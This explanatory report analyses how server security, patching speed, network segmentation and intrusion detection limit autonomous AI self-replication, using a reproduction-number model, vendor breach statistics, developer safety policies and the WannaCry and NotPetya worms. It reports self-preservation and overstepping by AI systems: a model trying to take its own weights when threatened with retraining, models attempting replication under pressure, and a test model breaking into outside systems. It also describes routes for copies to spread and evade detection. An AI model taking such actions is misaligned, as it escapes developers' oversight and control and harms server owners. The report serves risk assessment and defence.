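# How much server security limits autonomous AI replication

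## What an AI would need in order to run copies on other people's servers

In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. AI companies and government institutes study this because it could put a system beyond its developer's control. A company can switch off a model in its own data centre, but once copies run elsewhere, somebody has to find each one and shut it down.

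An AI needs computers to run its copies, and nearly every suitable computer belongs to someone who already defends it, well or badly, against human intruders. Better server security might stop an AI from gaining computing power altogether, only slow it down, or lead it to pay for computers instead of breaking into them.

A working copy has two parts, the weights and the harness. The weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and no copy can run without them. The harness is the software around the model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. To run at a useful speed, large models also need a GPU server, a computer with graphics processors. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two models. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model copied in the study, fill about 119 gigabytes. It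 runs on two of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one older A100 processor, at $1 to $2 an hour.

### The conditions for replication

*RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests for replication skills, divides the task into four capabilities: obtaining weights, deploying onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, which means keeping hold of the new computers and staying out of human control. This section divides the task slightly differently because a server owner's defences affect only some steps. The AI must have weights to copy, reach a suitable GPU server, gain control of that server or pay for it, get the copy to run, and keep the copy undetected.

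Securing the target server does not affect whether an AI can obtain the weights it needs to run there. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so getting them is no obstacle. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so one of those models would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems. That is a real barrier, but it depends on the security of a handful of companies rather than on the security of other people's servers. Air and colleagues mention two ways around it. In substitution, a capable system installs a different, freely available model. In distillation, it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Either way, the new model would probably be weaker than the original.

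Most machines on the internet lack the processors to run a large model, and many of those that have them sit behind other machines and accept no connections from outside. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and open to attack is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they did not test that step. Owners can make such servers harder to reach by keeping them off the open internet, but capable models are getting smaller, so more machines can run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a high-end consumer graphics card can run models with up to about 40 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), which is enough for Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion. If models of that size become good enough at the whole replication task, gaming computers will be suitable hosts as well as data centres.

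Gaining control of a server is the step people usually think of when they talk about security. Intruders often rely on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Intruders can also get in without a software flaw if they obtain credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a user's identity to a computer. An AI that rents a server needs neither an exploit nor stolen credentials, but it must get past the provider's identity and payment checks.

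Getting the copy to run mostly takes technical skill. The machine needs enough memory and disk space, the weights have to arrive complete, and the software that serves the model has to start. But an intruder who controls a server may still be unable to run a copy on it if the owner's security settings allow only approved programs or restrict what the machine can download from outside. Staying undetected depends on how closely the owner monitors the server and how quickly they act.

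### Ability, inclination and who starts the process

An AI that can replicate may never try to. Air and colleagues separate propensity, whether a system seeks to replicate, from capability, whether it would succeed, and they measure only capability. The earlier work they review on propensity has mixed results. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. But the AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, while measured capability rose from 5%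 to 60%.

The high figures come from situations that researchers built to provoke the behaviour. They show that models can become inclined to behave this way, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens in ordinary use. For open-weight models, the model's own inclination matters less than it seems to, because a person can give the model that goal. That person would be releasing a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, with a language model inside it. Safety training offers little protection against this, because anyone who has the weights can remove it by further training.

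A person who releases a worm can choose a model that fits common hardware, pay for the first servers, and start again after every failure. An AI acting on its own from inside a company starts with none of these advantages and may also have to steal its own weights. For someone whose server is attacked, however, the two cases are much the same, because both intruders get in through the same vulnerabilities and the same protections stop them. Evidence from ordinary computer crime therefore applies to both.

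### Four kinds of protection

Owners and software makers can reduce the number of vulnerabilities through more careful programming, safer default settings and fewer services that face the internet. This is the only protection that works at the moment of the break-in against an attacker who knows of a vulnerability that the defender does not. If an attacker knows of a vulnerability before a fix exists, it is called a zero-day, and owners cannot patch it until someone writes the fix.

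Patch lag is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a machine. Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of the fix to the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. A machine is exposed from the day attacks begin until its owner installs the fix. If attacks start 5 days after the release and the owner patches on day 30, the machine is exposed for 25 days, while an owner who patches on day 4 avoids the attacks. Faster attacks can therefore offset the benefit of faster patching. The security controls that Anthropic planned in October 2024 included a rule that employees' devices lose access when they fall behind on critical updates, until they install them (Anthropic, 2026).

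A third protection limits what an intruder can reach after a successful break-in. Intruders often get into an unimportant machine first and then move to others on the same network, which specialists call lateral movement. Segmentation obstructs this by dividing the network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Giving each program and employee only the credentials they need also obstructs it. This matters for replication because the machine that faces the public is often a web server with no graphics processors (GPUs). An AI that takes over the web server gains no hardware it can run on unless it can get from there to the GPU servers behind it. Air and colleagues note that real web applications rarely expose login details for the underlying machine, so an attacker would usually need extra steps of this sort.

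If other defenses fail, a server's owner can still detect a copy and remove it. A copy of a large model leaves traces, including a big file transfer, a new program that serves a model, unusual load on the processors, and network scanning if it looks for more targets. Anthropic's 2024 list adds decoys, including fake model weights, which no legitimate user has a reason to touch. But companies that own GPU servers move and run large models every day, so most of the traces look like normal work. Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication took in their tests with a median dwell time (the time an intruder spends in a network before being detected) of 10 days, from the security company Mandiant's 2024 report. That median covers all kinds of intrusions, many by people who tried to avoid detection, and a program that occupies expensive processors may well attract notice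 sooner. Detection also achieves little without thorough removal, because another copy can get in the same way if the owner deletes the first but leaves the vulnerability or the stolen credentials in place.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an infection by the average number of further people whom each patient infects. The same measure suits copies of a program. The reproduction number is the average number of further working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it, and a simple version has three factors:

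reproduction number = attempts per day × chance that an attempt yields a working copy × days before removal

The population grows only if the reproduction number is above one. In an invented example, each copy makes 2 attempts a day, 5% of attempts yield a working copy, and a copy lasts 14 days. The reproduction number is 2 × 0.05 × 14 = 1.4, so the population grows. If owners remove each copy after 3 days instead, the number falls to 0.3. If copies still last 14 days but owners halve the success rate to 2.5%, it falls to 0.7. Either change makes the population shrink, as the table shows for a starting population of 100 copies.

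| Invented case | Attempts per day | Chance of success | Days before removal | Reproduction number | Copies in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 5% | 14 | 1.4 | about 540 |
| Faster removal | 2 | 5% | 3 | 0.3 | fewer than 1 |
| Harder targets | 2 | 2.5% | 14 | 0.7 | about 17 |

Security can prevent growth without being perfect. It has to keep the average number of new copies each copy makes below one, and it can do so through whichever factor is easiest to change. Fewer vulnerabilities, faster patching and network segmentation lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Segmentation also keeps one successful attack from giving access to many servers. Detection shortens the life of a copy.

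The formula uses the mean number of days that a copy survives, which a few long-lived copies can raise well above the median. Suppose that owners remove nine copies out of ten after 3 days, but the tenth stays on a forgotten server for 120 days. The median lifetime is 3 days, but the mean is 14.7, which is long enough for the population to grow if the other numbers in the formula stay the same. A few poorly monitored servers can therefore sustain a population that would die out if every server were well monitored. This is a reason for caution with the median detection times that security companies tend to publish.

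The formula also assumes an endless supply of targets, but each machine that a copy occupies or an owner repairs leaves one fewer to attack. If attempts fall at random on a fixed pool of vulnerable machines, a reproduction number of 1.4 drops to one once about 29% of the pool has been occupied or repaired. The formula also treats all machines as equally vulnerable, but a 5% chance of success might mean that attempts succeed 5% of the time on every server, or that they succeed half the time on a tenth of servers and never on the rest. In the second case, the copies spread quickly through the vulnerable tenth and then stop, and further securing the other servers makes no difference.

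The number also leaves out speed. A copy that makes twenty attempts a day and is removed after 1.4 days also gives a value of 1.4, but each generation takes a tenth of the time. Luck matters while copies are few. In the starting example, a single copy that makes 28 independent attempts over its 14 days leaves no successor about 24% of the time, and its line eventually dies out about 47% of the time. A number below one guarantees decline only if no new copies arrive from outside. A person who keeps relaunching a worm, or an AI that can pay for servers, could maintain a population that would otherwise shrink.

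### Replication in developers' safety policies

The companies that build the most capable models publish policies on which abilities call for stronger safeguards, and two of these policies no longer count replication as one. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, early signs that a model could replicate would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of weights. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint", which would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation but would not automatically bring in the stricter protections. A model would reach the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and Anthropic named replication as one of the abilities that such skill might lead to.

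The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) briefly explains the downgrade, although a reader's comment under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had not explained it. According to the changelog, Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it came to believe that replication ability at the level first considered did not warrant ASL-3. In February 2026, the company completely rewrote the policy and dropped replication from the thresholds. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for the automation of research. An AI that copied itself could still fall under the threshold for misaligned systems, but only if it might carry out sabotage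 that raised the odds of a global catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes Tracked Categories, which can hold up a model's release, from Research Categories, which OpenAI only studies. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Replication used to be part of an older category, "Model Autonomy". OpenAI split up that category in April 2025 and made replication a Research Category because it considered the threat models not yet mature enough.

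OpenAI counts under replication only what a model could do "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", and cybersecurity is a Tracked Category. A model that could copy itself by breaking into well-defended servers would therefore still face a barrier to release under the cybersecurity category. The change left replication by other means, such as earning money and renting computers, without a barrier of its own. Anthropic's four thresholds include none for cybersecurity.

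OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had met the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework, Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had begun preparing a new version of the framework two weeks earlier, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused a training run, the largest of its kind that it had planned, and tightened its own monitoring. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process that triggered it. OpenAI expects the monitoring to add about 20% to the computing cost of the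 work it covers.

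## How fast known flaws are attacked and how fast they are patched

Patching protects a server only if the owner installs the fix before an attacker arrives. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimates each year how soon attackers start using known flaws. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, reports how long patching takes, using records from companies that scan their customers' computers for vulnerabilities. Nobody collected these figures to study autonomous replication, but they describe many of the machines that an AI would have to break into.

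### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

Exploits were also the most common way in for the sixth year running, starting 32% of the 2025 intrusions whose entry route Mandiant could identify. Persuading staff over the phone came second at 11%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches, gives a similar share for exploits, 31%, up from 20% a year earlier. So even perfect patching would not have blocked the way in that about two thirds of these intruders used.

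A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even when most vulnerabilities are attacked after the fix. In an invented sample of ten vulnerabilities, attackers use four of them 40 days before the fix and the other six 15 days after it. The mean is −7 days, but an owner who always patched within 10 days would have avoided six of the ten attacks. A few very late attacks can have the opposite effect. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported that 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days. The mean that year was still 5 days after the fix.

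The mean also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody attacked, which are nearly all of them. It is based on the first known attack anywhere in the world, while most servers are attacked later or never. For example, in 2025 at least two groups used a vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a fix existed, and three more used it after Microsoft released fixes in late July. Owners who patched immediately were in time to stop only the later three groups.

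The recorded dates of first attacks are approximate. Victims often do not disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, so the first attack may have happened earlier than recorded, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days*.

Mean time to exploit can fall because attackers are using more zero-days, which means faster patching helps against a smaller share of attacks. It can also fall because they are getting quicker at using vulnerabilities that already have a fix, and faster patching then matters more than it used to. Both seem to be happening. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days in internet-facing business software. Attacks on vulnerabilities with a fix are also speeding up. In the 2023 sample, they were most likely to start within a month of the fix, and nearly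 all had started within six months. *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, a report by the security company Flashpoint on vulnerabilities that are already public, found that its own version of time to exploit fell from 745 days to 44.

Flashpoint's figure of 44 days and Mandiant's of −7 differ by 51 days because the companies count different things, so neither figure is much use without its definition. The choice of average also matters. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from when a vulnerability is published to when it is added to the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. In 2025 the median was 5.0 days and the mean was 28.5 days.

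### How long repairs take

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which had 1,526 entries in February 2026. When CISA set it up in November 2021, it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix listed vulnerabilities within two weeks by default, or within six months if the vulnerability's CVE number dated from before 2021. The order does not bind private companies, but many use the list to decide what to patch first, and researchers use it to compare patching from year to year.

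Verizon looked at listed vulnerabilities in more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 the organisations completely fixed 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and left 16% entirely unfixed, up from 12%. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had more listed vulnerabilities to deal with, 16 instead of 11.

The same report also tracks whether each vulnerability on each machine is still open. The data come from the scanning company Qualys, which published the details in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). The table shows the percentage still open at various times after CISA listed the vulnerability, for reporting years that run from November to October.

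| Days after listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Organisations completely fixed only 26% of their vulnerabilities, even though just 9% of individual cases stayed open for a year. Each affected machine is a separate case, and a vulnerability is completely fixed only when all of them are patched. A company that patches 950 of 1,000 affected machines has closed 95% of the cases, but an intruder can still use any of the other 50.

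Patching teams worked as fast in 2025 as in 2024, with a median of 9 days from detection to repair for the cases they eventually closed. Qualys blames the 2025 setback on the workload, which grew from 295.8 million cases to 527.3 million. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, concludes that no gradual increase in staff or tools can close the gap and that organisations need automated repair. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated repair, and the company's own figures give some reason for doubt. Between 2023 and 2024 the workload grew faster, by a factor of about 2.4, yet patching improved at every point on the curve. The heavier workload may well have caused the 2025 setback, but a growing workload evidently doesn't always make patching worse.

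Patching in the first week has changed less. In each of the four years, 60 to 70% of cases were still unpatched after seven days, and Verizon suggests this may be close to the best any process can do when people have to assess, test and approve each fix. An attacker who moves within a week of a vulnerability's listing will therefore find most affected machines unpatched.

The curve is an imperfect guide to patch lag. The clock starts when CISA lists a vulnerability, which can be long after the fix is released, so the real lag is often longer. Vulnerabilities listed late in the year have been observed for less time, which makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it should. Qualys also gives figures for calendar year 2025, in which 12% of cases were still open at 90 days, compared with 20.6% in the first set. Qualys says the two sets differ slightly because of their dates, but the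 difference is large, so the share still open at 90 days is less certain than the decimal place implies.

Everyone in the sample pays a company to look for vulnerabilities, and owners who never scan their machines probably patch them more slowly. The records also include many computers inside company networks that outsiders cannot reach directly. A scan of the whole internet would include forgotten servers but miss these internal machines.

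### How to read a patching curve

An invented example shows why the end of the curve deserves as much attention as the middle. A software maker releases a fix that 1,000 machines need. Owners patch half of the machines within 30 days, but they never patch a fifth of them. If the owners who do patch work at a steady rate, the number of open machines follows this formula:

open machines after t days = 200 + 800 × e^(−0.0327t)

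The 200 are machines that nobody will ever patch. The 800 are machines that somebody will eventually patch, and the number still unpatched shrinks by the same proportion every day. The next table compares this starting case with two improvements. In the first, the owners who patch do so twice as fast, which cuts the median from 30 days to 15. In the second, the speed stays the same but owners neglect 100 machines instead of 200. The last row shows the total exposure over a year in machine-days, where one machine-day is one machine open for one day.

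| Invented case | Starting point | Patching twice as fast | Half as many neglected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open after 7 days | 836 | 706 | 816 |
| Open after 30 days | 500 | 313 | 438 |
| Open after 90 days | 242 | 202 | 147 |
| Open after 365 days | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Machine-days of exposure in a year | about 97,500 | about 85,200 | about 64,000 |

Doubling the speed of patching halves the median patch time, which looks like a large improvement in a yearly report, but it cuts total exposure by only 13%. Halving the number of neglected machines shortens the median by just five days but cuts exposure by 34%, because the 200 neglected machines account for 73,000 of the original 97,500 machine-days of exposure.

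After seven days, however, the faster owners have fewer open machines (706) than the more thorough owners (816). Speed is therefore the better defence against an attacker who strikes early and moves on, while thoroughness is better against one who keeps trying for months.

Repair times for real vulnerabilities can have a tail as long as this one. Qualys found that half of the cases of Spring4Shell, a vulnerability in a popular framework for writing business software, closed within 49 days, but the slowest repairs took so long that the average was 266 days.

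### Why the remainder matters more to some intruders

An AI that needs somewhere to run a copy can use any suitable server, so its options depend on how many vulnerable servers there are anywhere. An owner who patches quickly protects only their own servers. By contrast, a spy who wants one particular company's files has to break into that company, and if it patches quickly, other companies' neglected servers are no help.

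Criminals who mine cryptocurrency are in a similar position, because they also want processors and care little who owns them. Attackers first used one vulnerability in WebLogic, a program that runs business applications, 71 days after its disclosure, when a fix had been available for more than two months. Server owners took 242 days on average to install the fix, and a group of criminals used the vulnerability to install mining software on a large scale.

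In the previous section's starting example, a copy makes 28 attempts in its life, so it needs a success rate of only 3.6% to replace itself. The 9% of cases that stay open for a year would be more than enough if every one of them were on a reachable GPU server.

The 9% amounts to about 47 million cases, but one machine can account for several, and few machines are both suitable and reachable. If one case in 10,000 led to a usable GPU server (a proportion invented for illustration), there would be at most 4,700 hosts, which would be a serious but limited problem. The scale of the problem therefore depends heavily on the proportion of open cases that lead to usable hardware, which none of these patching statistics measure.

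Unpatched vulnerabilities also tend to cluster on the same servers. If each server had ten listed vulnerabilities, and each vulnerability had an independent 9% chance of still being open after a year, 61% of servers would have at least one open vulnerability. In practice, an owner who has forgotten a server has probably forgotten all ten fixes, so the open vulnerabilities are concentrated on fewer servers. That lowers the number of possible hosts but makes each one easier to enter, even after a clean-up that closes one of its vulnerabilities.

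### Differences between kinds of system

Companies patch desktops and laptops fastest. In Qualys's study of 52 prominent vulnerabilities, half of the cases on these machines closed in under 14 days, because most companies update them automatically. Servers and network equipment take longer, since installing a fix can mean shutting down something the business depends on. The median time to close a case was 116 days for a vulnerability in a backup program, 125 days for the one in WebLogic and 232 days for one in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment. Qualys chose vulnerabilities with unusually complete attack records, which favours famous ones, so its results may not hold for other vulnerabilities.

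Replication is a greater concern because large models need servers, and servers are among the last machines to be patched. The security company Tenable sorted listed vulnerabilities by product type in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The share of machines left unfixed was above 50% in nearly every category. It was highest for software development tools, followed by virtualization software, which lets one physical computer act as several.

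Network devices such as routers, firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) gateways matter because they are a good starting point for lateral movement, although they are no use for hosting a large model. Verizon's 2025 report found that owners fully fixed barely half of the attacked vulnerabilities in these devices, and took a median of 32 days (SecurityWeek, *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*). In the 2026 report, the devices' share of breaches rose from 1.5% to 5%, although Eclypsium (2026), which sells protection for such devices, notes that part of the rise comes from a change in how Verizon classifies cases.

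Only 6% of the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Voice phishing accounted for 23%, the compromise of another company for 17% and stolen credentials for 16%. An intruder with the password to a cloud account may be able to start new servers in it, including GPU servers, without exploiting any software, and patching the existing servers does not prevent this.

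Owners are slow to fix insecure account settings. One of Verizon's partners studied the cloud accounts of companies that supply other companies. Owners fixed half of the accounts that lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) in about a month, but left roughly 32% unfixed. They took almost eight months to fix half of the cases of weak passwords and excessive permissions. In a separate dataset, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without multifactor authentication at a company that rents out computers. Given these figures, the easiest way into a GPU server may often be a poorly secured account rather than unpatched software.

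### How long intruders stay

Patching comes too late to stop an intruder who is already inside, so how long an AI copy survives there depends on detection. Mandiant's median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected, fell from 146 in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the latest increase probably reflects attackers' growing skill at avoiding detection. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases in which North Koreans took remote jobs under false identities.

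Organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took a median of about 9 days to do so, while those that learned of it from an outsider took 25. In 14% of cases the attackers told the victim, usually to demand a ransom, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). These cases make the median for ordinary crime a doubtful guide to how soon a replicating AI would be detected. A copy that needs only computing power has no reason to announce itself, but its load on the processors may reveal it, so the median could be too low or too high for replication.

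A few intrusions last far longer than the median. Those that involved Brickstorm, a hidden access program that spies install on network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Ordinary monitoring software often cannot run on these devices, and many companies delete their logs after 90 days, which erases the evidence of how the intruder got in. An intruder who also controls a router can return after the owner cleans the GPU server that runs an AI copy, even if that server is closely watched. The 393-day average covers only the time until detection, and removal can take longer.

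### Most vulnerabilities are never attacked

Counts of unpatched vulnerabilities can make the internet look easier to attack than it is. Qualys found that only 357 (0.74%) of the 48,172 vulnerabilities made public in 2025 were remotely exploitable, had working demonstration code, and were being used by attackers. An owner who promptly patches those few and leaves the rest for later is safe from most actual attacks. Even a listed vulnerability may be harmless on a particular server because a firewall blocks access to it or the affected feature is switched off.

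Qualys and Rapid7 differ on whether attackers are exploiting a larger share of vulnerabilities. In Qualys's figures, the share has stayed between 0.52% and 0.74% since 2022. Rapid7, which counts only the more severe vulnerabilities, saw it rise from less than 0.1% to 0.8% over the same period, as the number under attack rose from 7 to 146. Better detection could explain part of that rise. Both companies still put the share below 1%.

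Attackers also lose interest over time. Verizon and a partner studied about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years and estimated the chance of a new attack within the next 30 days. That chance falls by about half after 30 days without an attack, halves again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year without an attack, a vulnerability is about as likely to be attacked as one that nobody has ever exploited. If this always held, many of the machines that remain unpatched would be fairly safe.

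Many known vulnerabilities never go a year without being attacked. Of the 991 listed vulnerabilities with recorded attack activity in the previous 12 months, nearly half were attacked almost constantly, on 96% of days on average. Four fifths of these had been in the public catalogue since before 2024. Attackers keep using old vulnerabilities because enough systems remain unpatched to make the attacks worthwhile.

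Attackers ignore about 99% of published vulnerabilities because, according to Verizon, somebody has to develop each exploit and maintain the equipment that searches for targets, and attackers can do only so much of this at once. Verizon adds that AI could remove this limit. If developing an exploit takes almost no work, attackers no longer have to choose a few promising vulnerabilities and drop the rest. If they had used 5% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025, the total would have been about 2,400 instead of 357. Teams that already leave most cases open after the first week would have had nearly seven times as many urgent fixes to make. Old vulnerabilities that were never worth the trouble would also become useful to attackers, putting unpatched machines at risk.

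Evidence from 2025 and early 2026 shows little of this yet. Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026 for malicious use of its models. These users mostly asked for help with familiar techniques. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique that appeared in one or none. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

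But these findings describe weaker models than the ones now in use. When Verizon released its report in May 2026, it acknowledged that the data predated the latest advances. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit known vulnerabilities from months to hours. Since then, OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The low share of vulnerabilities attacked reflected how much time human attackers had, so it is weak evidence about which ones a capable AI would not attack.

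Even if exploits became easy to write, not every vulnerability would be dangerous, since many only crash a program or reveal a little data without giving anyone control of the machine. But the way most organisations decide what to patch would become less effective. CISA lists a vulnerability only after somebody has attacked it, and in 2025 owners had fixed 12% of cases before the listing. Waiting for a listing works tolerably well when attackers concentrate on a few hundred vulnerabilities a year, but it would work much worse against an intruder that could write a new exploit for whatever it found on a server.

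## WannaCry, NotPetya and the price of unknown flaws

In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world less than seven weeks apart, both using exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They are the most recent major cases of their kind, and researchers know fairly well what helped them spread and what stopped them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses the two cases to estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI could write exploits of the same quality.

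### Two worms from one leak

The NSA had the exploit EternalBlue by 2012 and used it for espionage for at least five years. It attacked a file-sharing feature in older versions of Windows and gave an intruder full control of a machine without a user clicking on anything. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft early in 2017, Microsoft released a fix on March 14, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14. The WannaCry worm struck on May 12, 59 days after the fix, and the NotPetya worm on June 27, 105 days after it. The flaw had been a zero-day for years, but owners could have patched it before either worm struck.

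WannaCry, a worm written by North Korean hackers, copied itself between machines over the internet, encrypted each victim's files and demanded a ransom. About 400 million computers had been vulnerable before the flaw was fixed. The worm infected some 230,000 of them in seven hours, and the number doubled about every 1.2 hours. Then the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that each copy tried to reach a gibberish web address and stopped encrypting files if it found a page there. He registered the address for a small fee, which slowed the worm sharply. Nobody is sure why the hackers included this off switch, but Hutchins thinks the worm may have escaped before they finished it.

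When Hutchins found the kill switch, WannaCry had reached less than 0.1% of the machines that had been vulnerable in March, and it was still growing. Patching had reduced the number of targets but had not brought the reproduction number below one. A mistake by the worm's makers stopped it, and defenders cannot count on a similar mistake next time. Newer software did better, since Microsoft knew of no WannaCry infection on Windows 10.

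Russian state hackers created NotPetya to attack Ukraine. They first broke into the maker of an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian companies used. From there the worm spread only inside each victim's network. It used the leaked exploits on unpatched machines and passwords collected from infected machines to get into patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole network of patched ones. The shipping company Maersk used the accounting program in its Ukrainian operation and nearly lost all its data worldwide. A backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

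NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines, nearly three times as many as WannaCry, even though it could not spread over the internet from one organisation to another. The 670,000 figure is uncertain because it traces back to one anonymous expert in Ukraine. Segmenting networks and controlling passwords more tightly would have limited NotPetya more than faster patching of machines that were already nearly up to date.

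### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure is better supported and rests mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion of lost revenue further down their supply chains. Their total excludes Ukrainian companies and all governments, but it includes sales that competitors may have picked up. A second estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, is only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti scaled up a £6 million loss at English hospitals. They have little confidence in the result, and their upper estimate is $4 billion.

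Both worms could have done much more damage. If WannaCry infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another 12 hours, with no off switch and no fix available, the worm would have infected about 248 million computers. Halstead and Righetti think that number is too high, because defenders would have disconnected machines and the worm would have started to run out of targets. They estimate that the worst versions of both attacks would have cost roughly $100 billion, partly because the insurer Lloyd's estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion for similar scenarios with tens of millions of infected machines.

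The dollar figures have little bearing on autonomous replication, since an AI that runs copies on other people's servers has no reason to wipe them. The infection counts are more relevant, but they greatly overstate how many machines a large model could spread to. WannaCry was a small program that could run on nearly any old Windows computer, while a large model needs a GPU server.

### Elite exploits as the bottleneck

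Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is getting what they call an elite exploit. An elite exploit meets four conditions:

- it needs no action by the victim, such as opening an email or visiting a website;
- it lets the attacker run any program on the machine from a distance;
- it gives at least an administrator's level of control;
- it works on more than 10 million systems.

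They think developing an elite exploit is harder than all the other work on a destructive worm combined. If so, anything that made such exploits easy to produce would let many more people release worms.

The historical evidence comes from a list of 17 major worms between 1999 and 2017. Twelve of them did not use an elite exploit, and ten of those spread through email. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. Worms of this kind disappeared as email filters improved and Microsoft made updates automatic, which raised the share of Windows XP users with current software from 5% to 90%. Their disappearance is good evidence that ordinary security measures can end a whole type of attack. The only major worms since 2009 have been WannaCry and NotPetya, and both appeared shortly after elite exploits leaked.

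Halstead and Righetti also looked at which elite exploits have turned up in real attacks. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, keeps a public list of those that attackers have used. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 287 entries from 2020 onwards, and nine exploits seemed to qualify as elite, four from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025. Seven worked against phones or messaging apps, and two against Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint, which companies run on their own servers. Spyware companies and governments were behind the attacks, and the researchers could not trace any of the nine to a lone amateur or an ordinary professional hacker. However, nobody has checked the model's sorting, and an exploit that its owner uses quietly may stay off the list for years, as EternalBlue would have.

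Russia and North Korea may have had elite exploits of their own when they used the leaked one in 2017. They may have preferred to save those for spying, since a worm exposes its exploit on the first day. The leaked exploit already had a fix, so it was about to lose its value anyway.

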